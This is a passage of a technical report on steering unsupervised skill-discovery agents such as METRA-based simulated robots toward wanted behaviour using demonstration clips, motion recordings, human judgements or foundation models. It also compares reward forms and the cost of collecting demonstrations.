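# Human feedback and foundation-model feedback for guiding agents that learn skills without a task reward

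## Why an agent that learns without rewards needs to be told what is wanted

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which a simulated robot learns a set of distinct behaviours without being given a task. A standard test robot is a simulated two-legged cheetah. After this kind of training, the cheetah rolls over and over in every direction open to it, because rolling takes it to many different places and the training rewards only variety. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) use this example to motivate *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, writing that people would prefer the cheetah to run and that a real robot that moved like this could damage itself.

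Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with the same unguided method and found that it moved mainly by rolling. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, imagine a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, which completes the delivery but not in a way people would want. Unguided exploration can also waste computation. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, point out that a large environment contains many irrelevant or hazardous regions, so an agent that explores all of it evenly wastes computation on useless or harmful skills.

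The cheetah does well by its only measure, which includes no term for what people want, so none of this is a malfunction.

### The parts of the learning problem

A *state* s describes the agent's situation at one moment. For one version of the cheetah, it is a list of 18 numbers; in versions where the agent sees only a camera image, it is that image, at 64 by 64 pixels. An *action* a is what the agent does next, which means choosing six numbers for the cheetah and 21 for a simulated humanoid. The action leads to a new state s′, and the step from s to s′ is a *transition*. An *episode* is a series of transitions, 200 of them for the cheetah.

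A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. After every transition the agent receives a *reward*, a single number r. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the sum of rewards over an episode. This sum is usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

A *skill* is a policy π(a|s, z) with one extra input, a vector z that stays fixed for the whole episode. One value of z might make a robot walk left and another might make it walk right, so a single network holds many behaviors and z selects one.

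Designers ordinarily write a reward to fit each task, but there are two reasons to avoid this. The first is that writing a reward takes expert effort. Kim and colleagues add that a movement involving many joints is hard to capture in a formula, and that several goals are hard to balance in one number. When they guided training with a hand-written reward for running, it worked for the cheetah but did poorly for the four-legged robot, which has more joints to coordinate. The second reason is that an agent trained on one task's reward tends to be good at little else, while skills learned without a task can be reused for many tasks. In *METRA*, for instance, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) froze a set of learned skills and trained a higher-level controller to choose a new skill z every 25 or 50 steps.

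The task reward was the only part of training that specified what the designer wanted. Removing it saves the designer the work of writing a reward, but leaves nothing in training to indicate which skills are wanted.

### How METRA rewards variety

Three of the guided methods in this report (those of Kim, Yang and Luan and their colleagues) build on METRA, and Hussonnois and colleagues use a closely related method. All of them belong to a family called distance-maximising skill discovery.

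The family arose from a weakness in older methods, which maximised the mutual information between skills and states. Mutual information is high whenever an observer could tell from the state which skill the agent is performing, and an agent can achieve that while hardly moving. If skill 1 holds one leg slightly raised and skill 2 holds it slightly lowered, the two are perfectly distinguishable, so the objective gives the agent no reason to make them differ more. METRA therefore makes the reward depend on how far apart the skills take the agent.

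For this it needs a notion of distance, and it learns one. A neural network φ maps every state to a point in a *latent space*, a space of few dimensions (two, in several of the experiments) that has the same dimensions as z. The reward for a transition is

r_skill = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The difference φ(s′) − φ(s) is the agent's movement in the latent space during one step, and multiplying it by z measures how much of that movement is in the direction z. METRA trains φ and the policy together to make this reward large. Without a constraint, training could inflate every reward just by scaling up φ, so METRA requires that ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart. Two states k steps apart can therefore be at most k units apart in the latent space, and the reward is largest when φ uses its few dimensions to represent whatever takes the agent longest to traverse.

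Suppose one step takes the agent from φ(s) = (2.0, 1.0) to φ(s′) = (2.6, 1.8). The movement is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the maximum allowed for a step. METRA's continuous skill vectors also have length 1. Under the skill z = (1, 0), the reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Under z = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as the movement, it is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the most any step can earn. Under z = (−1, 0), the same step earns −0.6. The agent therefore earns the most under each skill by travelling as far as it can in that skill's direction, and different directions produce different behaviours.

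The cheetah's rolling follows almost directly from the algebra. Ignoring the discount, the rewards over an episode sum to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz, where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last, because the intermediate terms cancel. The starting state also drops out when averaged over skills, so Park and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of φ(s_T)ᵀz, which depends only on the final state and the skill. When they plotted the learned map φ for two of their robots, its two dimensions tracked the robot's position on the floor. Under such a map, an agent that rolls to a distant spot gets the same reward as one that runs there in the same number of steps.

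The usual measure of success, *state coverage*, has the same gap. It is how much of the environment the learned skills reach. For walking robots, Park and colleagues compute it by dividing the floor into unit squares and counting those that sampled runs enter. METRA was a real advance by this measure, as the only method they compared that learned to move two of the robots around from camera images alone. But the count does not depend on posture, and Yang and colleagues later found that methods with about the same coverage flipped the cheetah at very different rates.

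### Two places where guidance can enter

Guidance means giving the agent a *guidance signal*, w(s), a number that is high for states people want and low for states they don't. It can enter the reward in two ways.

The methods of Kim, Yang and Luan and their colleagues multiply:

r = w · r_skill.

The methods differ slightly in what they score. Yang and colleagues score the state the agent arrives in, Luan and colleagues score the state it leaves, and Kim and colleagues score the whole transition.

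Hussonnois and colleagues add instead:

r = r_skill + β · r_human.

Here r_human comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements to predict how much they would like a given state and action. The designer sets the weight β.

The choice between the two forms matters. As an illustration with invented values, take the skill z = (1, 0) again and suppose that people like upright states and dislike rolling ones. In the multiplied form, let w be 1 for upright states and 0 for rolling ones. In the added form, let r_human be +1 for upright states and −1 for rolling ones, with β = 1.

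| What the agent does in one step | r_skill | Multiplied form | Added form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves forward, upright | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Moves forward, rolling | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Stands still, upright | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves backward, upright | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Moves backward, rolling | −0.6 | 0 | −1.6 |

In the multiplied form, an upright agent that stands still receives no reward, so it has to travel through states that people like. However, w can only cancel a rolling agent's reward, not penalize rolling. Cancelling the reward also removes the penalty that a rolling agent would otherwise receive for going the wrong way.

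The added form can punish the agent, but it also rewards standing still, and that reward grows with β. At β = 10, an upright agent receives 10 per step for doing nothing and 10.6 for moving forward, so it has little reason to move. Hussonnois and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a higher weight produces skills that agree better with human preferences but are less diverse.

The multiplied form can also be read as a limit on distances in the map, which is how it began. Kim and colleagues first put w into that limit, replacing ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ w. This shrinks undesirable regions on the map, so an agent gains little by crossing them. However, the signal reaches the agent only after φ has had time to learn the new distances. Kim and colleagues therefore moved w from the limit into the reward, and reported that the agent learned markedly better. Luan and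 colleagues made the same change for stability, since their w changes whenever a person supplies new labels.

Luan and colleagues call the two versions "nearly equivalent", which seems safer than calling them equivalent, as Yang and colleagues do. The derivation rescales φ by w at each state, and the rescaled reward matches the original only where w is the same at both ends of a step. This condition fails at the border between good and bad states. The derivation also requires dividing by w, but Yang and colleagues set w to 0 for undesirable states in their main experiments. This matters little in practice because all three methods train on the multiplied reward.

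### Why potential-based shaping would not stop the rolling

Adding a helpful extra reward is an old idea in reinforcement learning, under the name *reward shaping*, and its best-known form was designed to do the opposite of what guidance does. In potential-based shaping the designer picks a function Φ(s), the potential, that estimates how good each state is, and adds to the task reward the quantity

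F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

(The capital Φ yields a single number and is unrelated to METRA's map φ.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved that an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy come out best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

When the shaping reward F is summed over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving a discounted total of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If every final state has zero potential, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) states for episodes of finite length, only −Φ(s_0) remains. Every policy that starts from s_0 gets that same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Lecture slides from Brown University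 (2024) cover the undiscounted case: the shaping rewards around any loop of states must add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Other kinds of added reward don't have this guarantee. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, describes an agent learning to ride a bicycle that rode in circles to collect a badly designed bonus.

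If Φ is 1 when the cheetah is upright and 0 when it is rolling, and there is no discount, the shaping reward is −1 for going into a roll and +1 for coming out of it. An agent that rolls for most of the episode and then gets up receives the same total shaping reward as one that never rolls. Shaping might still affect which behaviour the agent finds first, but it gives the agent no lasting reason to stay upright. It would preserve the best policy for the underlying reward, which in skill discovery is the reward that made the cheetah roll.

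METRA's own reward resembles shaping because it is the difference between the values of two successive states. Unlike shaping, METRA does not set the last state's value to zero, and its whole objective depends on that value. Multiplying the reward by w stops the values of the intermediate states from cancelling, so the total depends on the route as well as the destination, as it must for someone who dislikes rolling.

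Müller and Kudenko build their potential from the judgements of a small, inexpensive vision-language model, a model that relates images to text. They can tolerate its mistakes because a wrong potential slows learning but does not change the goal. Guidance, by contrast, is meant to change which behaviour comes out best, so an error in w or r_human can change it in the wrong direction. The accuracy of the signal is therefore a central question for every source of guidance.

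### Three jobs in "human involvement"

Papers on guided skill discovery often promote their methods as needing little human involvement. But that involvement consists of three separate jobs, and a method can remove one while leaving the other two unchanged.

A person first has to decide what the agent should or should not do, for example that the cheetah should not roll. This *intention* then has to be turned into numbers, for example by a rule that sets w to 0 whenever the cheetah's body tilts past 90 degrees. After training, someone has to check whether the agent does what the person intended, which may mean watching it move. Yang and colleagues' claim that their method "eliminates the need for human involvement" is about producing the signal, since they are comparing it with methods that need a pre-defined function or human feedback. People still wrote the descriptions of good and bad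 behaviour, and ten people judged videos of the results.

The three sources of guidance differ mainly in how they turn what people want into a signal for the agent. With demonstrations, people supply recordings of behaviour to imitate or avoid, and a network trained on those recordings scores what the agent does. With human ratings, people judge the agent's own behaviour during training, and their judgements determine the signal. With a foundation model, which is a large model pre-trained on broad data, people describe what they want in writing, and the model either scores the agent's states or writes the rule that scores them.

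## Guidance from demonstrations

Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, starts from two sets of video clips, one showing behaviour they want and the other showing behaviour they don't. The clips contain only images, with no record of actions or rewards. Most of the experiments on the cheetah and the Quadruped, a four-legged robot, use four clips of each kind.

### From eight clips to a reward

In the first of two training stages, a network learns to tell the two sets apart. It takes a pair of adjacent frames, s and s′, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which later serves as the guidance signal w(s, s′). Every pair from a wanted clip carries the label y = 1, and every pair from an unwanted clip carries y = 0. Kim and colleagues minimise binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting things into two classes:

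L = −E[ y log w(s, s′) + (1 − y) log(1 − w(s, s′)) ].

For a pair from a wanted clip, only the first term contributes to the loss, which is 0.11 if the network outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. Nobody labels single frames, so if a wanted clip opens with a stumble, the network learns to score the stumble as wanted.

If both sets contain equally many pairs, the network minimizes its loss by outputting p₁ / (p₁ + p₀), where p₁ is how often a transition occurs in the wanted clips and p₀ is how often it occurs in the unwanted ones. So w compares two sets of clips and does not measure quality in general. When the unwanted clips show random flailing, a high w means the movement looks more like running than like flailing. For a movement that resembles neither set, w depends on how the network extrapolates.

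In the second stage Kim and colleagues freeze this network and train METRA's map φ and the policy together, to maximise

E[ Σₜ w(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ))ᵀz ], subject to ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 for adjacent states.

This adds a single line of code to METRA. With a coefficient of 2 on w, an undecided output of 0.5 leaves METRA's reward unchanged, a confident "do" roughly doubles it, and a confident "don't" brings it close to zero.

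### Is the multiplier the same as the limit?

Kim and colleagues move w from the limit ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ w(s, s′) into the reward by defining a rescaled map φ̃(s) = φ(s) / w(s, s′). Dividing the limit by w appears to give ‖φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s)‖ ≤ 1, and substituting φ = wφ̃ into the reward makes w a multiplier.

The trouble is at s′. Its rescaled position uses the signal for the next transition, w′ = w(s′, s″), and not w. Written out in full, the original step is

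φ(s′) − φ(s) = w (φ̃(s′) − φ̃(s)) + (w′ − w) φ̃(s′).

The multiplied reward keeps the first term and drops the second. The dropped term is zero where w stays the same from one transition to the next. Elsewhere, its length equals the change in w times the distance of φ̃(s′) from the origin, and METRA's training spreads states far from the origin. For a state 20 units from the origin, a change of 0.1 in w makes the dropped term 2 units long, while the longest step the rescaled map allows is 1.

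Luan and colleagues acknowledge this in their derivation. They assume that w is continuous, so that it hardly changes between neighbouring states, and they call the step an approximation. Even this may overstate its accuracy, since a small change in w can still matter far out on the map. Requiring w to be equal for all neighbouring transitions would not solve the problem, because w would then be constant everywhere the agent can go and provide no guidance.

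The two versions can also favour different behaviour. In an invented example, place B is ten steps from place A whether the cheetah runs or rolls, the cheetah is upright at both places, and w is 1 for running and 0.1 for rolling. Under the limit, A and B can be at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 apart on the map, because the rolling route connects them. The reward depends only on the two endpoints, so running and rolling get the same reward, which is at most 1. Under the multiplier, A and B can be 10 apart, so the reward can reach 10 for running but only 1 for rolling.

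In practice, training enforces the limit only on transitions the agent has tried, and only through a penalty, so the effect would be weaker than this. But the experiment is consistent with it. When Kim and colleagues trained the Quadruped with the limit, its running reward fell at first and it took a long time to stand up again. They attribute this to the delay while φ learns the new distances, though bad routes that count as short under the limit may also have contributed. Either way, the argument for the multiplier depends on how well it trains, since the algebra does not show that it is the same objective.

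### What DoDont learned

Kim and colleagues ran each of these tests with four random seeds. They compared DoDont with plain METRA and with METRA guided by a hand-written reward instead of the network.

| Test | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | DoDont against METRA | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (Cheetah, Quadruped) | Running | Random actions | Higher running reward and wider coverage | Worked on Cheetah, struggled on Quadruped |
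| Avoiding an area (Cheetah, Quadruped) | Moving right | Moving left | Kept mainly to the safe side, where METRA went everywhere | Did very well |
| Avoiding unsafe movement (Cheetah, Quadruped) | Running | Rolling or flipping | Ran with less rolling and flipping | Failed to capture the intention on Cheetah |
| Kitchen, six tasks for a robot arm | Recordings from D4RL, a public dataset | Ten clips of random actions | Completed more tasks | Did not learn the tasks well |

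The hand-written reward did best where the intention was simplest. For the hazardous area, it was 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other, and no set of clips is likely to improve on that. For the cheetah, Kim and colleagues subtracted a flipping reward from a running reward. This failed because running tilts the body, which sometimes triggered the flipping penalty, so the agent had trouble learning to run at all. The network avoids this problem because it scores the whole movement at once, and a cheetah that tilts as it runs still looks like the ones running in the clips.

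DoDont does more than copy its demonstrations. The Quadruped learned to run in all directions, although the running clips show only a few. It still ran in several directions when Kim and colleagues used only one clip of wanted behaviour and one of unwanted behaviour. This makes sense because w favours a way of moving, while METRA's part of the reward spreads the skills out.

A good w is not enough without a good diversity reward. SMERL and DGPO, two older methods, add a mutual-information diversity reward to a task reward. Kim and colleagues used the network's output as the task reward in both. The robots learned to stand upright near the starting point, and the arm learned only two or three of the six kitchen tasks.

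The same team also tried adding w to METRA's own reward in the test where the cheetah has to avoid an area. None of the weights they tried worked as well as multiplying the reward by w, though they say careful tuning might close the gap. On the Quadruped, they also tested removing the discouragement by raising every w below 0.5 to 0.5. With the coefficient of 2, this gives unwanted movement METRA's full ordinary reward. The running reward dropped early in training and took a long time to recover, so the unwanted clips had been helping the agent learn.

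The printed scores come from a different setting, in which the agent learns only from stored data. Kim and colleagues added their network to HILP, a method related to METRA that learns from such data, and tested it on 16 tasks with two datasets. By their averages, DoDont beat plain HILP in 26 of the 32 combinations, tied in one and lost in five. The Quadruped's walking score rose from 542 to 753 on one dataset and fell from 605 to 568 on the other. The clips of wanted behaviour in this experiment showed the same tasks the agent was later tested on, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge gave DoDont an advantage over HILP.

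### Who made the videos

For the Cheetah and the Quadruped, no person demonstrated the behaviour in the clips that Kim and colleagues describe as human intention. To make the desired clips, they trained an expert agent on each task with the true task reward for more than two million steps, using SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and saved images of the expert acting in the simulator. Their unwanted clips came from ExORL, a public collection of data from exploring agents, which they describe as mainly undesirable random behaviour. People chose which behaviour belonged in each set and wrote the task reward.

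So the wanted clips show agents that can already run. Using them is a fair way to test whether eight clips carry enough information to guide skill discovery, and for these robots they seem to. It does not test whether people can supply such clips for a robot that nobody has yet taught to run. If a reward good enough to train an expert already exists, there is much less reason to use demonstrations.

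A running reward had been good enough to train the Quadruped in the clips, which makes the hand-written reward's failure on the Quadruped harder to interpret. A reward can evidently be good enough to teach one way to run and still work badly as a multiplier on METRA's reward, which is a narrower problem than being unable to write a formula for running.

They do acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the clips show the same simulated robot and simulator used in training, and such footage is not readily available in real applications. For future work, they suggest learning from ordinary video or from the output of video-generating models.

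### When the classifier learns the floor

Cross-entropy falls whenever the network separates the two sets, using whatever difference is easiest to find. In the camera-based versions of these environments, that difference may be how the floor looks in the images.

METRA spreads its skills out by position, but an agent that sees only camera images cannot tell where it is on a uniform floor. Researchers therefore paint the floor with a colour gradient, without which, according to Kim and colleagues, METRA cannot learn diverse behaviours from images. But if the running clips happen to show only blue ground and the rolling clips only orange, a network that checks only for blue achieves a loss near zero. During training, that network gives a high w to a cheetah rolling across blue ground, so METRA's objective favours more rolling.

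With four clips in each set, such coincidences are hard to avoid. More footage would help only if it showed both running and rolling on the same ground.

Kim and colleagues saw this risk and designed their tests to avoid it. In the tests of how the robot moves, the agent received lists of numbers instead of images, and the network judged pictures with the ordinary uncoloured floor. They used the coloured floor when testing whether the agent avoids an area, because there the network should learn location, which the colour shows. Their successes at preventing rolling therefore come from set-ups where the shortcut was unavailable. A real robot with one camera would not have a second, plainer view for the network to judge.

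This failure did occur when Yang and colleagues used DoDont as a baseline on the camera-based cheetah without blocking the shortcut. They traced its poor results to a classifier that relied on ground colour and gave high scores to bad postures that did not appear in its clips. They also note that DoDont sometimes needs the robot's numerical state alongside the images to work properly.

### Reference motions for a body with many joints

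DoDont condenses its clips into one number per transition, which may be too little guidance for a body with many joints. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with 23 joints. Each of its actions consists of 69 numbers, compared with six for the cheetah. When they ran METRA on it, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. The number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, and almost all of them are unwanted twitches.

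The RGSD method uses 20 motion-capture recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. Each lasts two to five seconds and gives the pose of the whole body in every frame. Such recordings suit humanoids especially well. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a paper on humanoid movement, notes that humanoids have almost the same shape as people and that human motion is among the easiest behavioural data to collect at scale.

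RGSD has no w. It uses the recordings to decide what the skill vectors mean before the agent starts practising. An encoder μ maps each state to a vector of length 1 with 16 components. Training takes a frame from one recording, with encoding a, another frame from the same recording, with encoding p, and frames from other recordings, with encodings nⱼ. It then minimises

L = −log [ exp(aᵀp/T) / ( exp(aᵀp/T) + Σⱼ exp(aᵀnⱼ/T) ) ],

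where T is a constant. For vectors of length 1, aᵀp reaches its maximum of 1 when the two point the same way. The loss therefore pulls frames of the same recording together and pushes different recordings apart. It worked almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.99998 between a frame and the mean direction of its recording. Each recording thus ends up with a direction of its own, z_m.

The agent then practises with the reward

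r = C + κ μ(s)ᵀz,

where C and κ are constants. In 70% of the simulations, z is the direction of a recording and the agent starts from a random frame of it. The reward is highest when the agent's state matches the recording, so the agent learns to imitate, and the episode ends if its body strays too far. In the other 30%, z is a random direction, and the agent has to find a behaviour that fits it. One policy learns both, so what it learns by imitating carries over to the new skills.

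Two details should keep the agent from earning this reward by freezing in one pose, even though every frame of a recording has nearly the same encoding. The encoder receives the last five frames together with a counter for progress through the motion, and the rule about straying also cuts off an agent that falls behind.

Rho and colleagues measured imitation by the average distance between the agent's body parts and those of the person in the recording, and by a statistical score for how closely the motion as a whole resembles the recording (lower is better for both). They compared RGSD with Meta-Motivo, a strong imitation-learning method. RGSD copied the recordings more exactly, with the smaller distance on four of the five kinds of motion, but Meta-Motivo usually looked more natural, with the better resemblance score on four of the five.

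The larger gain is in variation. When Rho and colleagues sampled skills close to each recording's direction, RGSD produced punches that reached a range of targets and sidesteps that turned by different amounts, although the recorded sidesteps contain no turns. CALM, another imitation method, did badly on the same test, and its resemblance score for walking worsened from 1.4 to 15.5. CALM was trained only on the exact directions of the recordings, whereas RGSD was also trained on directions in between. A good resemblance score shows that the varied motions keep the style, but not that they are new. The evidence for novelty is mostly pictures of the motions and plots of their paths.

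In a harder test, the humanoid had to reach a goal in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving in a given style. When told to go backward to a goal in front of it, RGSD's humanoid took a wide detour so that it could keep moving backward. Meta-Motivo's went backward only if the goal was behind it, and CALM's eventually ran forward instead. Across three seeds, only RGSD kept to the style consistently.

It is less clear that RGSD is better than DoDont for bodies with so many joints, because Rho and colleagues did not include DoDont in their experiments. They argue that guidance like DoDont's is too high-level for such bodies, which is plausible given how METRA alone behaved. Besides the recordings, their humanoid had help from a rule that ended an episode whenever it fell, and the same rule applied to the other methods.

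An attempt to build RGSD on METRA failed because the humanoid's observations describe its body relative to itself, without its position in the room. After a full cycle of walking, the body returns to its starting pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is zero and METRA gives no reward for the walk. Adding the position to the observations would let METRA reward progress, but skills would then differ mainly in where they go, regardless of how the body moves. Adding a clock made training unstable. RGSD therefore builds on DIAYN, an older mutual-information method. DIAYN tolerates skills that barely differ, but the recordings compensate by setting out clearly different motions in advance.

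RGSD depends on its recordings. All 20 show something the agent should do, and there is no equivalent of DoDont's unwanted clips, so a person who wants to rule out a behavior must use another method, as the team did for falling. The team leaves blends such as walking while punching to future work. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with RGSD, adds that the recordings largely determine which skills the agent learns, and that preparing a diverse enough set can be costly. Its method replaces recordings with competition between simulated robots in games such as boxing and air hockey, whose rules take only a few lines of code.

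## What expert demonstrations cost and where they cannot be had

Kim and colleagues call video inexpensive to collect, but Hussonnois and colleagues write that expert demonstrations are generally expensive and therefore scarce. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, add that demonstrations may require domain experts. Both views can be right, because a clip that takes seconds to label may show a behaviour that was very hard to produce.

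The clearest figures come from teams that collected many recordings. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, hired people to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, had people operate robot arms in 52 buildings. *Pixel Motion Diffusion is What We Need for Robot Control* (2025) describes a smaller set of recordings made for one robot arm. Some recordings cost researchers almost nothing. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) counts more than five million human games on a public server for NetHack, a dungeon game drawn in text characters. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) offers human games as public downloads.

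| Collection | Size | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft play | About 4,500 hours | About $90,000 for the play behind the results, $160,000 including unused play |
| House-building in Minecraft, by the same players | About 420 hours | About $8,000 |
| DROID | 76,000 successful episodes, 350 hours | 50 people, 18 robots, 12 months |
| Recordings for one robot arm | 1,000 episodes | At least 100 episodes for each task |
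| NetHack games on the public server | Over five million games | No payment to players, who were playing anyway |

### Where the money and time go

Baker and colleagues paid people $20 an hour to play Minecraft, recruiting them through a freelancing site and telling applicants they needed no experience of the game. Experts would presumably cost more. These players used their own computers, and Minecraft is one of the most widely played games in the world.

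Even so, about $70,000 of the $160,000 paid for gameplay that the team did not use in its results. Faults in the recording program spoiled some of it, and the rest was for ideas the team dropped. A budget based only on the hours in the finished dataset would have left out about 44% of what the team paid its players.

With robots, the operator's recorded time can be a small part of the cost. At $20 an hour, DROID's 350 hours of demonstrations would cost only $7,000. But each of its 18 stations needed a robot arm with a gripper, three stereo cameras, a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers, two computers and a wheeled desk. Each station produced an average of about 19 hours of successful recordings over the year.

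The robots may have stood idle for much of that year, but preparation also took time. The project aimed for variety, so collectors had to set up repeatedly in new scenes. For each one, a collector moved the station, positioned the cameras, calibrated them with a checkerboard and entered a list of possible tasks. The collector then typically recorded up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes, before moving on.

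Collectors also marked about 16,000 episodes as failures, or 17% of all attempts. Khazatsky and colleagues released the failures with the rest but did not count them in the dataset's size.

The cost of labelling depends on what the learning method needs. Crowd workers wrote up to three separate instructions for each DROID episode, possibly more than 200,000 sentences in total. To build a filter that finds clean Minecraft footage among web videos, Baker and colleagues paid workers to sort 8,800 screenshots. This labelling cost about $320, half of it in platform fees. DoDont needs only one label per clip, so almost all of its cost comes from obtaining the clips.

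Switching to a different robot can require recording new demonstrations. *Pixel Motion Diffusion is What We Need for Robot Control* lists DROID among its datasets, but it also uses 1,000 new episodes recorded on a different arm for fine-tuning and testing. To record them, a person moved a leader device and the arm copied the movement. DROID's 350 hours of public data may still have helped, but they did not remove the need for new recordings.

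A change in what researchers want to learn can have the same effect. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) needed recordings of games that included the player's current goal with each action. The existing file format had no field for goals, so the paper extended it and generated a new dataset. This is practical when a program plays the games, but researchers cannot ask the players of five million old games what their goals were at each step.

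### Bodies that nobody can steer

Paying for demonstrations helps only if someone can perform the behaviour. DROID's operators hold a controller, and the robot's gripper follows the hand. Their input consists of three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper closes, and software works out how to move the arm's seven joints to match. People can do this because a hand moves in the same ways as a gripper.

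The simulated humanoid that Yang and colleagues used takes 21 numbers as input at every step, and an episode lasts 400 steps, so a person controlling it directly would have to choose 8,400 numbers while keeping it from falling. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method, FoG, with Kim and colleagues' DoDont on this robot. They note that Kim and colleagues reported no humanoid results, "probably because demonstrations of a humanoid robot are challenging to obtain", and add that they had the same problem themselves.

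For their tests of DoDont on other robots, Yang and colleagues took the eight clips from agents they had already trained with FoG. Kim and colleagues had likewise recorded trained agents. This works only if some agent can already perform the behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that no existing skill-discovery method could make the camera-based humanoid stand up, so they had to hang it from a string to study running postures. Their experience shows that humanoid demonstrations are hard to get from trained agents, but it is weaker evidence about other methods, such as recording a person's movements.

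### Qualities that are easier to recognise than to perform

Yang and colleagues also trained the humanoid to move in a "twisted" posture. They then showed ten people pairs of videos, one from FoG and one from METRA, and asked which was more twisted, without defining the term. People chose the FoG video 90% of the time. They could evidently recognise a twisted posture, although nobody had written a formula for it or demonstrated it on the robot.

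Yang and colleagues give this posture as an example of a task where demonstrations may be infeasible because human performance is limited. The example is weaker than it looks, since most people can twist their own bodies, and a camera or motion-capture suit could record them. But they can't easily use the robot's 21 controls to produce the posture while the robot travels across the floor.

The argument is stronger for agents with bodies unlike ours. A person can see whether a four-legged robot is running or rolling, but cannot show it how to run on four jointed legs. A person who recognises a twisted posture on sight can also judge one that appears in no demonstration. When a skill is hard to demonstrate, it makes sense to ask a person or a foundation model to judge the agent's attempts instead.

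### Behaviour that is dangerous to record

DoDont's unwanted clips have to show the behaviour people want to prevent. Simulated robots can flip thousands of times without damage, but collecting a few clips of a real robot falling badly might mean repairing or replacing it. A forbidden area poses a similar problem if the robot has to enter it to be filmed there.

This problem affects only the half of the clips that show unwanted behaviour, and mainly on real hardware. But a simulator does not solve all of it, because a person can't record a warning about a behaviour that nobody has thought of. Hussonnois and colleagues object that guidance fixed before training depends on what the user already knows and cannot adapt to dangers the agent discovers later.

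Bad examples are easy to collect from an agent that acts at random. Muslimani and Taylor collected 50,000 transitions from such an agent and gave every one the lowest possible reward. They trained a reward model on these transitions before asking a teacher for any judgements. With simulated teachers, the extra data significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 13.

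Random movement, though, demonstrates incompetence rather than danger. METRA teaches the cheetah to roll, a practised movement that carries it a long way and that random actions would probably seldom produce. A network trained with only random movement as its unwanted examples might therefore score skilled rolling quite highly.

Failed attempts, such as the 16,000 in DROID, are another possible source because they arise without anyone planning them. Without editing, they would suit DoDont poorly, because it would label every pair of frames in a failed attempt as unwanted. An attempt to pick up a cup may fail only because the gripper slips at the end, but the correct approach would also be labelled unwanted.

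### Play without actions, and play that is too weak

The NetHack recordings of human games show what appeared on the screen but not which keys the players pressed. *The NetHack Learning Environment* suggests using the recordings for imitation learning, but a method that learns by copying actions cannot copy these players directly. It can directly copy a bot called AutoAscend, which played the dataset's games with recorded actions, according to *NetHack is Hard to Hack*.

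Behavioural cloning needs the demonstrator's actions because it trains a policy to predict them. DoDont never uses actions, so it could in principle use the human games to guide skill discovery even though their actions are missing.

A complete recording can also show play too poor to copy. In their 2026 paper on learning from games, Rho and colleagues had four people play five matches each against an agent trained for a simulated sumo contest, and the people won two of the 20. An agent that only imitated those players would have learned to play badly. This evidence is thin, though, because the four volunteers were not the best human players and the result does not show how well people could play with practice.

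Unskilled demonstrations also limit an agent less when they guide it than when it copies them. METRA still rewards distance, so an agent trained with DoDont can go faster or farther than its demonstrator, as long as the network classifies its movement as the desired kind.

### How far eight short clips go

Kim and colleagues address the cost of demonstrations by using very few of them. A four-legged robot given only two clips ran in several directions, which is evidence, at least for running, against Hussonnois and colleagues' argument that a shortage of demonstrations reduces the diversity of skills.

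DoDont used more than eight videos in its tests on stored data. For these, Kim and colleagues list 12 videos of wanted behavior per task and an entire public dataset of videos of unwanted behavior.

Eight clips are also easy to collect only after someone has found a demonstrator, and Kim and colleagues concede that footage like theirs is "not a readily available resource in real-world applications". DoDont greatly reduces the amount of footage needed but does not solve the problem of finding someone who can perform in it.

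### Video from the web

Minecraft players have put a great deal of footage online, without their key presses. Baker and colleagues recovered the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that watches a video and estimates what the player did at each moment. If o₁ to o_T are the frames of the video, the model estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T),

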